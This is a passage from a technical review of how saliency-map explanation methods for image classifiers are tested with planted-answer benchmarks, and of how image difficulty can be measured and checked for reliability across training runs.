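One approach tiles photographs of different classes into a grid, usually 2 by 2, and computes a map for the class of one cell. The score is the share of positive salience that lands in that cell:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the positive salience of pixel $p$. A map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. In the basic version, the classifier processes the whole grid, so a dog in one cell can raise the classifier's score for a different breed in another cell. Salience on the first dog may then be correct, even though the benchmark counts it as wrong.

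In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) removed this ambiguity with a design called DiFull. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores. The other three cells cannot affect the head for the top-left photograph, so any salience in those cells is an error. The researchers put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells to catch methods that highlight whatever resembles the class.

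The experiment covered 12 methods on VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with 2,000 maps per method, and used only photographs that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence. Gradient-based methods scored nearly perfectly. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one was connected to the output, because its weight for each feature map is an average over all positions. If a feature map responds equally to both photographs, they receive equal salience, and the score is at most 0.5. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, did not have this fault.

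RISE also did badly, because a disconnected pixel gets credit when it shares a random mask with a connected one. But Rao and colleagues used only 1,000 masks, an eighth of the usual number, and more masks would average out some of that noise.

A near-perfect score on DiFull is weak evidence in a method's favour. The gradient in a disconnected cell is zero by construction, so a gradient method scores well even if its map inside the connected cell is poor. On the ordinary grid, all the gradient-based methods except LRP put positive salience outside the correct cell almost as readily as inside it.

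Part of Grad-CAM's advantage on the ordinary grid came from the layer where researchers usually apply it. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last stage of the network, while Integrated Gradients goes back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied both methods at the last convolutional layer, the two located the correct cell about equally well. On VGG-19, even the pixel-level maps from Integrated Gradients outscored Grad-CAM's after heavy blurring.

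### Artefacts on relabelled photographs

DiFull establishes which cells cannot matter, but not which pixels the classifier used in the remaining cell. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) forced classifiers to use a known part of the image. They randomly reassigned the labels of photographs of two easily confused bird species, then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label was positive.

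If relabelling keeps each label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise, a classifier that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. For random labels this is 50%, because the bird no longer predicts the label. The test set for a pair of species had 200 images. The probability of guessing 95% of them correctly is less than one in $10^{40}$, so a classifier with that accuracy must rely on the artefact.

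Unless the images are relabelled, the correct answer for a saliency map can remain uncertain. In an earlier dataset, Adebayo and colleagues paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds and treated the background as the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on this dataset could classify accurately from either the background alone or the animal alone.

They trained 100 networks with five kinds of artefact: blur, changed brightness, shifted hue, pixel noise and a watermark. About 70 networks reached more than 95% accuracy. They tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides segments of the image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. SHAP estimates each region's average contribution over many combinations of the other regions.

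The score was the percentage of total salience, ignoring sign, inside the area that the artefact could alter. It should have been close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the area covered 40% of the image, where a random map would score 40%. No method consistently came close to 100%, and results depended heavily on the artefact.

The correct area is the same on images with and without the artefact, because the artefact's absence makes an image negative. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so a map for a negative prediction may be especially misleading. SHAP also detected large watermarks better than small ones, although users need the most help with artefacts they might overlook.

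In a further experiment Zhou and colleagues raised $r$ above 0.5, so that the bird carried some information again. They took the correct answer from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a gain among its contributors. The gain here is the classifier's accuracy above 50%. For a perfect classifier, the artefact's share must be at least

$$1.5 - r$$

so at $r = 0.8$ it should receive at least 70% of the salience. SHAP approximates Shapley values of the classifier's output, yet its salience fell clearly as $r$ rose only when the artefact was a watermark.

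### Simulated scenes

A single artefact gives the classifier a simple rule, but the rule can be more complex in SMERF, a benchmark built by Kim and colleagues. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and has up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: the letter A or B, a large box and a small box. The researchers chose a rule, labelled the images by it and trained a small convolutional network on them. They then compared images that differed in one object to check that the network had learned the rule.

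Under the simplest of the seven rules, the label is 1 if the large box is present. A more complex rule requires both boxes. Under a conditional rule, the large box determines the label when the small box is present, and otherwise the letter does. Kim and colleagues tested ten leading methods, several in more than one variant, with random maps and an edge detector as controls. They counted a map as successful if more than half of its salience fell on the relevant objects.

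Most methods succeeded on average under the two simple rules, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and DeconvNet (another method that passes signals back through the network) did not. One variant of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference image, was the only method to succeed on every combination of objects under both rules.

Every method performed worse on the five complex rules. Only one variant of LRP succeeded on every combination, and it did so for only one rule. Integrated Gradients was among the best methods overall, but it highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps. Performance also fell as the number of objects in an image rose, even when the rule stayed the same.

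Some of the planted answers under the conditional rules are debatable. When the small box is absent and the letter determines the label, SMERF counts salience on the large box as an error. But the network has to distinguish the large box from the small one, so some salience there may be legitimate. This problem doesn't affect the simple rule about the large box, where several methods already failed.

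### Pixels that help without carrying information

A classifier can also benefit from pixels that say nothing about the class. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus background light, $x_1 = s + n$, and a neighbouring pixel contains only the light, $x_2 = n$. The second pixel has no statistical relation to the class, but subtracting it recovers the signal:

$$x_1 - x_2 = s$$

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) is a benchmark built to measure how much importance explanation methods give to suppressor pixels.

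The benchmark's images contain T-shaped and L-shaped tetrominoes, figures made of four blocks, blended into a background. In the linear problem, the class determines which shape appears, and each shape has its own fixed position. The multiplicative problem is the same except that the shape scales the background instead of adding to it. In the third problem, the shapes' position and rotation vary between images. In the fourth, called XOR, both shapes appear in every image. Each is lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match in this respect, so no single pixel is informative by itself.

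The three backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs. Smoothing makes nearby pixels resemble one another, so background pixels next to a shape become suppressors. Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on three types of network. The controls were two edge detectors, random values and the image itself.

No method was best in every test. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. With smoothed noise, an edge detector beat nearly all the methods on the moving shapes and on XOR. Two networks that solved the same problem about equally well could also produce very different maps.

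Whether highlighting a suppressor is an error depends on what an explanation is supposed to identify. Clark and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so they treat highlighting $x_2$ as an error. But the classifier's output depends on $x_2$, so a faithful map should highlight it. Their definition suits a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan are related to a disease. For a test of faithfulness, the results on independent noise are easier to interpret, because they involve no suppressors.

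### Salience and informativeness

If edge detectors can beat explanation methods, the methods may respond mainly to edges and other conspicuous structures. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (February 2026) with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. (Salience here means how much a structure stands out in the image, regardless of any saliency map.) They trained convolutional networks on three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, and in the third version no image did.

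The confounded networks relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a network rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both.

The researchers then computed maps for each test photograph with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, Deconvolution and Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP using gradients. For each map they divided the mean salience in the watermark's area by the mean over the whole image. A good method should give a much higher ratio for the confounded networks than for the others.

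All five methods highlighted the watermark for every network, including those trained without it. Whether the test image contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, while the kind of training data explained at most 3%.

Another experiment changed the lightness of whole images, again with the change either tied to the class, unrelated to it or absent from training. The researchers measured the share of salience that went to lightness rather than to hue or saturation, and report that the results support the same conclusion. They also found that watermarks received substantially less salience when bright pixels were encoded as small numbers. This may be because, under the formula for Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero, pixels with large values tend to receive more salience whatever the network has learned.

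One of the LRP variants had the settings Lapuschkin and colleagues used when they found the copyright tag on horse photographs. Their edits showed that the classifier relied on the tag, but the new result suggests that LRP might have highlighted it even if the classifier had not relied on it.

The study covers only methods that pass signals back through the network, so it provides little evidence about Grad-CAM or perturbation methods. The researchers also discarded the sign of the salience, and signed maps might have separated the networks better. Adding watermarks to half of the test images lowered the AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks from 0.90 to 0.87, so some salience on the watermark was justified even in those networks. But this cannot explain why the maps of the confounded networks, which relied on the watermark most, were so similar to those of the other networks.

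### Do the results carry over to photographs?

One objection to planted answers is that they come from artificial images or specially trained networks, and a network that learned to count white boxes may work quite differently from one trained on a million photographs. Clark and colleagues concede that a benchmark like XAI-TRIS may be too strict and lead people to reject a method that is fit for purpose. They also note that the moving shapes stood out more than most objects in real scenes do.

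Zhou and colleagues describe their experiments as "unit tests", the small checks that programmers run on software. If a method is supposed to reveal what any classifier relied on, it should do so when the answer is known. This argument is convincing within limits, because a clear failure refutes the claim that the method works for any classifier, even if it works well on some photographs.

Kim and colleagues make the stronger claim that SMERF scores are a rough upper limit on performance in realistic settings. They replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums and scored each method on the combination of objects it handled worst. Every method fell far below the threshold for success, even with simple rules. This fits their claim, but the objects were still white boxes and letters, and one type of background is weak support for a general limit.

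The rankings are less likely to carry over than the failures, since they already differ between the planted tests. Plain gradients were nearly perfect on DiFull but among the worst methods on SMERF. Integrated Gradients was among the best on SMERF, but in the watermark study its maps barely reflected what the networks had learned.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned explanation method before using it to interpret the real classifier. The test consists of training a network that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that the method finds that feature. If the test uses the same kind of images and the same type of network as the real application, much of the objection about artificial images no longer applies.

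### Complex reasoning as a form of difficulty

These constructions vary the complexity of the reasoning a task requires, which differs from how hard an image is to classify. In SMERF, the networks had learned their rules almost perfectly, yet the saliency maps got worse as the rules became more complex.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, replace images with inputs to logic gates such as AND and OR, so they can work out which sets of inputs are sufficient for each output. In their earlier experiments, no method captured all the necessary information in every scenario. They argue that a single score per input loses information about how inputs interact. For example, when both inputs to an OR gate are on, either is enough to turn the output on, so a map could reasonably highlight one or both.

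Zhou and colleagues point out that deletion also handles this case badly. Whichever input is removed first, the output stays the same, so the test counts that input as useless.

Networks can even be more accurate on problems that require more complex reasoning. On the XAI-TRIS images with independent noise, the networks classified 88% to 90% correctly in the linear problem and at least 99.9% in the XOR problem, which requires more complex reasoning. The researchers had made the shapes stronger in the XOR images so that the networks could learn the task. A difficulty measure based on classification errors would therefore rate the XOR images as easier.

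## Measuring how difficult an image is

How difficult an image is depends on which classifier or person is classifying it. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, note that difficulty scores for neural networks depend on the rest of the training data, the type of network and the training procedure. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares difficulty from the data, model and human perspectives. A benchmark of explanation methods also needs to distinguish the classifier whose saliency maps it scores from other models, because a difficulty measure computed from that classifier is self-referential. The alternative is a reference population, a set of other models or people whose errors define difficulty independently of the tested classifier.

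### The tested classifier's output

The measures that take the least compute need only one run of the tested classifier. The table shows four of them for the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.867 for "boat", 0.117 for "aeroplane" and 0.016 for "horse". Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest probabilities and $y$ is the true class.

| Measure | Formula | If the true class is "boat" | If the true class is "aeroplane" |
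|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | $p_{(1)}$ | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Margin | $p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}$ | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$ | 0.441 | 0.441 |
| Loss | $-\ln p_y$ | 0.143 | 2.143 |

An image is hard if the classifier's highest class probability is low, the margin is small, or the entropy or loss is high. Some papers, including *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021), compute the margin from logits instead of probabilities. In this example the logit margin is 2.

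Even the three measures that ignore the true class can rank images differently. Suppose the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes, and another image 0.5 for one class and 0.01 for each of fifty others. The highest probability is the same for both. The first image is harder by margin (0 against 0.49), but the second is harder by entropy (2.65 against 0.69). Margin compares only the two most probable classes, while entropy also increases when the probability is spread over many classes.

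### Two meanings of confidence

Confidence can mean the probability of the predicted class or the probability of the true class. The two are equal when the prediction is right, but when it is wrong, the probability of the true class is at most one half, even if the probability of the predicted class is high.

An image that the classifier confidently gets wrong therefore counts as one of the easiest under the first meaning and one of the hardest under the second. In the table, the classifier is equally confident in "boat" whether or not the picture shows one, and only the loss reflects the error. Confidence in the predicted class needs no label, so it can also be measured for new images once the classifier is in use.

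The deletion curve for the predicted class starts at the model's confidence in that class. Easy and hard images chosen by confidence therefore tend to have different raw deletion scores, even if their maps are equally good.

### The tested classifier's training

Large networks end up with almost no error on their training images, as Kwok and colleagues note, so their final output hardly distinguishes easy training images from hard ones. Several measures of difficulty are instead based on how the network behaves during training.

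Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count forgetting events, in which the network goes from classifying a training image correctly to classifying it incorrectly. If $\hat y_t$ is the predicted class at check $t$, the count is

$$F(x)=\sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_{t-1}=y \ \text{ and } \ \hat y_t\neq y\big]$$

Networks forgot some images often and others never. An image that a network never learns also has a forgetting count of zero under this formula, so it needs separate treatment.

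A benchmark can apply the same idea to test images by running saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, on them. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, record the first checkpoint from which the predicted class no longer changes:

$$h(x)=\min\{t:\ \hat y_s=\hat y_T \ \text{ for all } s\ge t\}$$

where $T$ is the last checkpoint. They developed the measure to detect people who try to copy a classifier by sending it many queries. It doesn't use the true class, so a network that settles early on a wrong answer makes the image look easy. The result also depends heavily on the training data. When the researchers measured the CIFAR-10 test images with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, very few of the images were easy.

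The error norm, or EL2N, is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer early in training:

$$\text{EL2N}(x)=\lVert p(x)-e_y\rVert_2$$

Here $e_y$ is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The probabilities in the table would give a score of 0.178 if the true class were "boat" and 1.237 if it were "aeroplane". The maximum is $\sqrt 2$, about 1.414. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) shows CIFAR-10 images scored after ten passes through the training data. The images with the lowest scores were simple, typical views of their class, while those with the highest were blurrier, or had strange angles or unexpected backgrounds.

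Variance of gradients (VoG) uses the derivative of the true-class logit with respect to each pixel. With $G_{t,p}$ as the derivative for pixel $p$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\bar G_p$ as its mean over $K$ checkpoints,

$$\text{VoG}(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\big(G_{t,p}-\bar G_p\big)^2$$

where $P$ is the number of pixels. The scores are then usually rescaled within each class. In *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2020), a test with two artificial clusters of points gave the highest values to the points nearest the boundary between the classes. For photographs, the timing of the checkpoints mattered. Early in training, low values partly reflected colour, such as red for apples, while late in training they went with uncluttered backgrounds.

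The derivatives in VoG are the simplest kind of saliency map. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024), which applies the measure to text, describes it as capturing how explanations change over time. A benchmark of explanation methods that selects images with high VoG is therefore selecting those whose gradient maps changed most during training, which could put gradient methods at a disadvantage.

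### Prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues measure difficulty by how far an image has to travel through the network before the network's answer is settled. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run all the training images through the trained network and store their representations at a series of layers, from the raw input to the final softmax.
2. Run the image of interest through the network. At each of those layers, find the 30 training images with the most similar representations and take the most common label among them. This nearest-neighbour classifier is called a probe.
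3. Find the earliest layer from which every probe agrees with the network's final prediction. The number of that layer is the prediction depth.

If $\hat y_m$ is the answer of the probe at layer $m$ and $\hat y$ is the network's prediction,

$$\text{PD}(x)=\min\{l:\ \hat y_m=\hat y \ \text{ for all } m\ge l\}$$

Suppose a network with six probes predicts "boat":

| Layer | 0 (input) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (softmax) |
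|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's answer | aeroplane | boat | aeroplane | boat | boat | boat |

The depth is 3. The "boat" at layer 1 doesn't count because the answer changes again at layer 2. An image that every probe classifies as "boat" has a depth of 0.

Baldock and colleagues used nearest neighbours instead of a linear probe because a probe could separate all the training images after the first convolution, which would have made them all look easy. Accuracy hardly depended on the number of neighbours. They considered using the true class instead of the predicted one, but that would have required a separate rule for misclassified images.

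They trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a simple fully connected network) and four datasets of small images. They report that prediction depth was highly consistent across random seeds and architectures on all four datasets. The agreement was stronger between the two convolutional networks than between VGG-16 and the fully connected one, perhaps because convolutional networks tend to learn similar solutions. Many of these comparisons use the mean depth over all 250 networks, which varies less than the depth from one network. Agreement is therefore likely to be lower in a benchmark that tests a single classifier.

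Depth also differs depending on whether the network trained on the image. Baldock and colleagues compared the two cases and identified four extremes, which they illustrate with CIFAR-10 birds:

- Small garden birds had low depth in both cases, and the networks nearly always classified them correctly.
- Birds in flight against a blue sky had low depth when the network had not trained on them and high depth when it had. To the network they looked like aeroplanes. Mislabelled images behave in the same way.
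- Ostriches had high depth as unseen images and low depth as training images. They were ambiguous unless the network had the label.
- Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird had high depth in both cases.

For images like the ostriches, the later layers often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. On the 100 most extreme cases, the probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the full network only 25%.

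Prediction depth for test images is normally measured only without training on them, so the birds in flight would count as easy even though the network nearly always gets them wrong. Confidence in the predicted class has the same flaw.

### Other models

The simplest measure from a reference population of models is the share of $M$ independently trained models that classify the image correctly:

$$A(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[f_m(x)=y]$$

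*Trivial or impossible* (2021) calls an image trivial if all the networks classify it correctly and impossible if none does. The share of networks that are correct cannot rank images within either group, because it is the same for every image in the group.

The consistency score is a more controlled version. It fixes the architecture and trains many networks on random subsets $S$ of the data that exclude the image:

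$$C(x)=\mathbb{E}_S\big(\mathbf{1}[f_S(x)=y]\big)$$

Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the images, so each image was absent from the training data of about 25 networks.

A low consistency score can mean that the networks disagree or that they agree on the wrong class. Baldock and colleagues distinguish these cases with a second score, the share of networks that predict the most common class. If ten networks all classify a boat as an aeroplane, the consistency score is 0 and the second score is 1. If four predict "aeroplane", three "boat" and three "horse", the scores are 0.3 and 0.4. The entropy of the networks' predicted classes also measures disagreement without using the true class.

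Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the models are the students and the images are the questions. A common version gives the probability that model $m$ classifies image $i$ correctly as

$$P_{mi}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the image's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the image separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5. If $a_i=1$ and ability exceeds difficulty by 2, it is 0.88.

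Unlike the simple share, this method accounts for how strong the models are. An image that half of the weak models classify correctly is easier than one that half of the strong models classify correctly. But the method needs answers from many models. Trivial and impossible images are also still a problem, because the data don't limit how easy or hard they could be.

All these measures require leaving the tested classifier out of the population. Even then, models with the same training data and a similar design may fail on the same images.

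### A separate pretrained model

One large pretrained model can replace a whole population. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, use models such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with captions. The model's next-to-last layer turns each image into a list of features, $g$. From a set of labelled images the researchers compute the mean features of each class, $\mu_y$, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the spread around the class means. They also compute the mean $\mu_0$ and spread $\Sigma_0$ of all the images together. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image is from a mean, relative to the usual spread in each direction. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is the difference between two of these distances:

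$$D_y(x)=(g-\mu_y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(g-\mu_y)$$

$$D_0(x)=(g-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(g-\mu_0)$$

$$\text{RMD}(x)=D_y(x)-D_0(x)$$

A low value means an easy image, one that is close to its own class and far from the average image. (The formulas printed in the paper have a minus sign in front of both distances, which reverses the scale described in its text.)

Take a single feature and two equally common classes with means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1 within each class. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 5. For images of the first class:

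| Feature value | $D_y$ | $D_0$ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The images at 4 and 0 are equally far from the mean of their class. The one at 0 has a much higher RMD because it lies halfway towards the other class.

Cui and colleagues ranked ImageNet validation images by RMD and ran a ResNet-34 on groups of 500. When they computed RMD from CLIP's features, the ResNet-34's error rate on the hardest group was close to 90%. The other pretrained models they compared separated hard images from easy ones less well. Some of the error on the hardest group may come from wrong labels, since a wrong label raises RMD and also makes a correct prediction count as a mistake.

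The choice of scoring model matters for other measures too. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) scores CIFAR-10 images by how a separate model confuses the classes. The scores capture meaningful ambiguity if the model's confusions follow a pattern, such as mistaking cats for dogs, but reflect noise if they are scattered.

### The picture

Other measures use only what is visible in the image. For an object with a box of width $w$ and height $h$ in an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the relative size is

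$$s=\frac{wh}{WH}$$

Occlusion is the hidden share of the object:

$$o=1-\frac{\text{visible area}}{\text{full area}}$$

Each object in an image with $N$ annotated objects appears alongside $N-1$ others. A small, heavily occluded object among many others should be hard to recognise. The pointing game's rule for difficult images, for example, combines object size with the presence of other categories.

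*The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), about traffic images, uses a weighted sum of several such measures, including the number of objects, their average relative size and the number of classes. The sum also includes the disagreement between detection models, so it depends on those models as well as on the image.

Boxes don't capture everything that makes an image hard. *How hard can it be?* (2017) also lists clutter, the object's position and its relation to the surroundings. In a follow-up experiment in *Trivial or impossible*, eight observers judged some properties of this kind directly, recording for each of 300 images how many categories it contained, whether there was a main category and whether the presentation was unusual.

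*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that models of the time performed around 20–30% better on isolated objects than on whole scenes. Cropping test images to the object can therefore make a benchmark much easier.

### People

The human error rate is the share of viewers who name the wrong class. It does a poor job of distinguishing hard images from easy ones when viewers have plenty of time, because they recognise almost everything. Researchers therefore measure how long viewers take to recognise an image, or limit how long they can look at it.

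*How hard can it be?* scores an image's difficulty by the time people needed to decide whether an object of a given class was present. The study covers all 11,540 training and validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012.

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, control how long people see the image. Each viewer sees a cross for half a second, then the image, then a patterned mask that interrupts further visual processing. The image appears for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. The viewer then picks one of 50 household objects, with no time limit. If $a_t$ is the share of correct answers at duration $t$, the minimum viewing time is

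$$\text{MVT}(x)=\min\{t:\ a_{t'}\ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ for all } t'\ge t\}$$

The experiment covered 4,771 images from ImageNet and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs people took of objects in their homes. Each image had 42 viewers, seven per duration, so a single answer can decide whether the image passes at a given duration. For a finer scale, Mayo and colleagues also count how many of the 42 answers are wrong, which gives an error rate across all durations.

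The shortest duration, 17 milliseconds, is unreliable online. Accuracy was twice as high on the crowdsourcing platform as in the laboratory at that duration, probably because many home monitors showed the image for about twice as long as intended. Mayo and colleagues estimate that measuring a sample of a few hundred images costs a few hundred dollars.

They cropped each image around the object so that viewers wouldn't have to search for it. As they acknowledge, the measure therefore leaves out clutter. If a benchmark runs the classifier on the uncropped photographs, a small object in a crowded street can have a short viewing time and still be hard for the classifier.

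### What each measure requires

| Measure | Needs the true class? | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, margin, entropy | No | One run of the tested classifier |
| Loss | Yes | One run of the tested classifier |
| Forgetting events | Yes | Repeated checks during training |
| Checkpoint at which the prediction settles | No | Saved checkpoints |
| EL2N | Yes | An early checkpoint, preferably from several training runs |
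| Variance of gradients | Yes | Saved checkpoints and access to gradients |
| Prediction depth | No | Hidden layers and the labelled training images |
| Share of models correct | Yes | Predictions from other models |
| Consistency score | Yes | Many networks trained on random subsets |
| Item response theory | Yes | Answers from many models on many images |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Yes | A pretrained model and a set of labelled images |
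| Object size, occlusion, other objects | To identify the target object | Boxes or outlines |
| Human error rate, minimum viewing time | Yes | Several viewers per image and, for viewing time, a controlled display |

### Three images in four orders

Suppose a benchmark has three photographs of boats. One boat is on a trailer in a car park, one is half hidden by reeds, and one is moored in front of a seaplane. The tested classifier relies partly on water to recognise boats.

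| | Trailer | Reeds | Seaplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model: boat | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Tested model: aeroplane | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Tested model: horse | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Other models that say "boat" | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Minimum viewing time | 50 ms | 250 ms | 100 ms |

Each measure ranks the images differently:

| Measure | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
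| Confidence in the predicted class | Trailer | Reeds | Seaplane |
| Confidence in the true class | Reeds | Seaplane | Trailer |
| Share of other models correct | Seaplane | Trailer | Reeds |
| Minimum viewing time | Trailer | Seaplane | Reeds |

Confidence in the predicted class is the right measure for studying how explanations behave when the tested classifier is unsure, especially in deployment, where no labels are available. Here, margin and entropy rank the images in the same order as confidence does. All three measures rate the trailer as easiest, although the classifier gets it wrong.

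For testing whether explanations help to diagnose the classifier's mistakes, the right measure is confidence in the true class, or equivalently the loss. This measure ranks the trailer last, and a faithful map for "aeroplane" might show what misled the classifier.

The share of other models that classify an image correctly is a suitable measure for claims about images that are hard for classifiers in general. It also lets a benchmark keep the same hard subset when the tested classifier changes. The reeds come last by this measure because most of the other models misclassify them. The tested classifier gets them right, but perhaps only because of the water.

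Minimum viewing time suits a study of whether saliency maps help people with images that they struggle to recognise. The image with the reeds is again the hardest by this measure, but the one with the trailer is now the easiest, because people recognise a boat out of water at a glance.

If the benchmark kept only the hardest of the three images, it would test explanations of a correct but uncertain prediction under the first measure, a confident mistake under the second, and a fairly confident, correct prediction under the other two measures.

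## Checking whether a difficulty measure can be trusted

The easiest way to find hard images is to run the tested classifier and keep the images on which its confidence is low. But then any peculiarity of that classifier affects both the choice of images and the scores of the saliency maps.

### When the tested classifier grades the images

The classifier is confident in its wrong prediction for the boat on a trailer, so a hard subset chosen by low confidence in the predicted class leaves out one of its worst mistakes. A hard subset chosen by low confidence in the true class will contain many boats out of water. Because the classifier relies partly on water, a faithful map for such an image may well highlight the surroundings and fail the pointing game. A low score on this subset therefore doesn't show that a method is unfaithful, since the subset contains many images on which the classifier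 gives the object little weight.

Confidence that is systematically too high or too low also distorts the choice of test images, because it moves some of them across the line between easy and hard. Training noise affects the choice too. Because training starts from random weights, a second network trained on the same data would have low confidence on a partly different set of images.

Self-referential measures can still be the right choice. Suppose a hospital uses one fixed network and wants to know whether its heatmaps are reliable on scans where the network's confidence is low. The network's own confidence is the right variable for that question, and it doesn't matter whether the same scans are hard for other networks. Training noise doesn't matter either, since the hospital will never retrain the network and the same scan always gets the same confidence.

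Self-reference becomes a problem when the conclusion is about hard images in general, or about a type of network. For those claims, a difficulty measure should give similar results when training is repeated, and the same images should be hard for other models. If the measure is based on confidence, the confidence should match the classifier's accuracy. Researchers also need to check that the "hard" images aren't simply mislabelled.

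### Repeatability across training runs

Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed several difficulty scores in each run, including loss, forgetting events, EL2N and variance of gradients. The scores varied substantially between runs, and generally more for harder images, which a benchmark is meant to identify.

Averaging over five runs left much of this variation. The median change in an image's rank between one set of five runs and another was 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score. For 50,000 training images, that is 1,500 to 5,000 places. When the researchers split the images into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of the images fell in different halves in the two sets of runs.

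The same study reports that a single weighted combination of the scores captures about 85% of their variation. The combination comes from principal component analysis, which chooses the weights to capture as much of the variation as possible. All the scores had almost equal weight, and the researchers interpret the combination as a common notion of difficulty.

The two findings are compatible because the 85% describes scores that were mostly averages over 40 runs. Suppose that an image's score in each run is a stable part plus independent noise, and that two single runs correlate at $r$. Two averages of $k$ runs then correlate at

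$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If $r=0.5$ (an invented value), averages of five runs correlate at 0.83 and averages of 40 runs at 0.98. A single run can therefore measure something poorly even when the average of 40 runs measures it well.

Combining several scores from the same few runs does not replace doing more runs. When Kwok and colleagues used the shared direction as a score, its rankings were about as unstable as those of a typical single score.

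Using more runs of one architecture does not remove the architecture's influence on the scores. Many images had significantly different average scores on different types of network. For most of the scores, the values for eight images sensitive to architecture were enough to tell a VGG network from a ResNet without error. These results all come from training images in one dataset of tiny pictures, so the exact figures may not apply to a test set of photographs.

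### The effect of selecting extreme images

Noise does more harm when a benchmark keeps only the most extreme images. Suppose that difficulty scores from two runs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they correlate at $\rho$. The benchmark keeps the hardest share $q$ of the images according to the first run, which means those with scores above a threshold $z$. The average scores of the selected images are

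$$\text{first run: } \frac{\varphi(z)}{q} \qquad\qquad \text{second run: } \rho\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{q}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution. For the hardest 10%, $z$ is 1.282 and $\varphi(z)$ is 0.1755, so the average in the first run is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If $\rho=0.5$, the average in the second run is 0.877. Half of the apparent extra difficulty has disappeared. Only about 32% of the selected images are also among the hardest 10% in the second run.

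This is regression to the mean. Some images entered the subset because they are hard, others because the first run happened to do badly on them, and that bad luck doesn't repeat. Selecting images by their average over five runs reduces the effect considerably. Given the correlation of 0.83 above, the selected images would average 1.46 in a second set of five runs. Choosing the images with one set of runs and measuring their difficulty with another keeps this bias out of the reported figure.

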